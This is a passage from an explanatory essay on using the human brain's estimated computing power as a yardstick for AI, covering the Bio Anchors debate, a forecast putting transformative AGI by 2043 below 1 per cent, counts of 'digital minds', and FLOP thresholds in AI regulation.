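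Yudkowsky also doubted that better methods are interchangeable with more computing power. *Bio Anchors*, a collection of extracts from Astral Codex Ten, includes his challenge to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the methods of 2006. That increase would roughly match ten years of progress if methods halved the computation needed about every three years. He thought the attempt would obviously fail. Gundlach and Fogelson's experiments partly support him. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew as the target became harder, so the extra computing power needed to make up for older methods varies by task.

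Holden Karnofsky replied that he used Cotra's report to set a rough upper limit, not to pick a date. If people could afford to train a transformative model by brute force in some year, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. He had already argued in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, that the neural-network anchors drive most of the result. Elsewhere on the blog, he argued that AI models would probably reach a size comparable to the brain's within about a decade, and that even the most extreme anchors would probably become affordable this century. These two claims depend less on exact estimates.

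Karnofsky's reply answers Yudkowsky only if brute force would eventually work. This is most doubtful for evolution, because the evolution anchor includes the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation a developer would need to simulate some version of the world in which they lived and competed.

Events have given both Cotra and Yudkowsky some support. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI has advanced mainly by scaling up known methods, as Cotra assumed, and that the revolutionary new approach Yudkowsky had in mind has not appeared. But Yudkowsky was probably right to expect AI well before 2050, which he did because he thought researchers would find a quicker route if the existing one proved slow. Kimi K2 has about a hundredth as many parameters as the lowest estimate of the brain's synapses. Models far smaller than a brain can do hours of skilled work, which suggests that having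 as many parameters as the brain has synapses is not a firm requirement, at least for software.

### A forecast of less than 1 per cent

A high estimate of the brain's computing power can make transformative AI seem unlikely to arrive soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, put the probability of transformative AGI by that year at 0.4 per cent. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They used the contest's strict definition, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and took human cost to be $25 an hour.

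They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. They estimated a 60 per cent chance of finding the algorithms, 40 per cent of AI learning faster than people do, 60 per cent of cheap and capable robots, and 46 per cent of building enough chips and power stations. Five more steps covered regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemics and economic depression. The least likely step, at 16 per cent, was running the AI for less than $25 an hour.

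They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, close to the extreme working value, and gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and 10,000 times as much. They thought 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient and energy-efficient than a brain, and would improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years.

Their view of hardware has held up reasonably well so far. Nvidia's H100 uses up to 700 watts and the newer B200 about 1,000, but the B200 does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per joule. If each two-year generation gained that much, efficiency would improve roughly 80-fold over 15 years. Sharma reports that at peak speed Nvidia's next design, Rubin, is no more efficient per chip than the B200, because it uses about twice the power. Its main advantage is memory that delivers data almost three times as fast.

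Their conclusion about cost depends much more on the figure for the brain. An H100 cost $34,000, or about $1 an hour over four years of continuous use. Ignoring electricity and other costs, $25 an hour pays for 25 chips, with a combined peak of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is equivalent to 50 brains at the central value, half a brain at the high value, and a 20,000th of a brain at the extreme value. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated hardware as a severe obstacle because they started near the top of the range. Better software can also cut costs much faster than better chips, as the International Energy Agency's figures on energy per AI task suggest.

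Even so, computing cost is not the main reason their forecast is so low. If the $25 step were certain, the result would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent, and if the supply of chips and power were certain too, it would be about 5 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, but argue that every step is necessary and that each figure assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Estimating probabilities on that assumption is hard, because a world that had already invented cheap AGI would differ from ours in ways that affect most of the later steps. The forecast runs to 2043, so nobody can score it yet.

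### The brain as a unit for counting

Two studies from 2026 use the brain, or a similar unit, to measure how much AI the world could run. Shiller estimates there could be hundreds of millions of "digital minds" by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He defines a digital mind by observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether it would be conscious. He also considered measuring the total computation of all such systems. This would avoid having to decide where one mind ends and another begins, but would require knowing what a given amount of computation means.

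Shiller therefore counts individuals mainly by the roles they fill, such as virtual friends, secretaries and characters in games. One of his two estimates starts from demand for these roles. The other starts from the supply of AI chips and depends on how much computing he assumes each mind uses, so doubling that amount halves the number of minds. He concludes that demand is more likely than computing power to limit the total. An AI secretary can count as one individual even if it uses less computing power than a brain, so his total is not a number of brain-equivalents.

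Sharma uses the brain as a unit of computing power and sets it at 10^16 FLOP/s, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale of the published range he cites. He says this figure fits reviews that count synaptic events as floating-point operations and adjust for the large share of neural energy used for communication. That adjustment is hard to justify, since energy use is a poor guide to FLOP. Sharma warns that his counts in this unit are accurate only to within a factor of ten.

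Sharma's framework adapts the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. If all of it ran computers at 10^12 FLOP per joule, they would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, equal to two billion brains by his figure. The same total equals two trillion brains at the low working value and only 20,000 at the extreme value. His main conclusion is that humanity could run far more computing than it does, since data centres use only about 0.24 per cent of the world's energy. This holds whatever a brain's speed is, so the comparison with brains mostly makes the numbers easier to picture.

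### "More powerful than the human brain"

In June 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to unveil a laboratory devoted to a hypothetical AI system that "exceeds the powers of the human brain". In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist and writer Dean Burnett (2025) called this claim "functionally meaningless". If power means energy use, any working chatbot already exceeds the brain's 20 watts, which is no achievement. If it means intelligence, there is no agreed way to measure it, even in people.

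He is right about the wording, but a writer could fix it by saying what the machine has more of. "Colossus 2 can do more arithmetic per second than a brain" is a clear claim, and it is true at all four working values if the chips run near their peak. A claim about ability can also be clear if it refers to tasks. The AI Futures Project, for example, defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A claim that a system meets this definition may be hard to test, and the computer's speed is not evidence for it without further argument. The headline's phrase lets a reader confuse the two kinds of claim.

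### How people assess AI now

AI Futures Project no longer uses the brain to estimate how much computing power advanced AI needs. It says benchmark performance is now better evidence, so its model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to predict when AI could take over all coding at a leading AI company. The model still includes computing power, because more of it speeds up both training and research. In 2026 the group reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The forecast still depends on a guess about what time horizon corresponds to full automation.

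Safety assessments also focus on what a model can do. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The dispute was about the model's abilities and the evidence for them, so comparing the amount of computation it used with the brain's would not have settled it.

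Some laws set thresholds for computing power, measured by the total FLOP used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A 2023 executive order in the United States required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

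The Act's preamble justifies the EU threshold by describing training computation as one rough indicator of a model's capabilities, given the state of the technology at the time, and not by any comparison with the brain. It says regulators should adjust the threshold as methods and hardware improve. Regulators can also estimate training computation before a model is tested, which helps them decide which models to examine. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP equals the brain's computation over 1,000 lifetimes of 32 years at the low working value, ten lifetimes at the central value and a tenth of a lifetime at the high value. Defining the threshold in lifetimes would have added this uncertainty about the brain to a quantity that developers can calculate fairly well.

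Thresholds in FLOP have a different weakness, because the same ability takes less computation every year. Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, already falls below the EU line, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below 10^26. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models.

Someone assessing a particular system can best use a brain ratio to check an argument about hardware. If a developer blames a robot's clumsiness on a slow computer, but the computer runs at 100 times the high working value for the brain, the assessor should look for another cause.

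The ratio of a model's FLOP/s to the brain's doesn't measure whether the model can write a working cyberattack or design a good experiment. GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have the same ratio if they ran on the same chips at the same number of FLOP/s, even though their abilities are very different. To tell them apart, an assessor has to test them on the tasks themselves.
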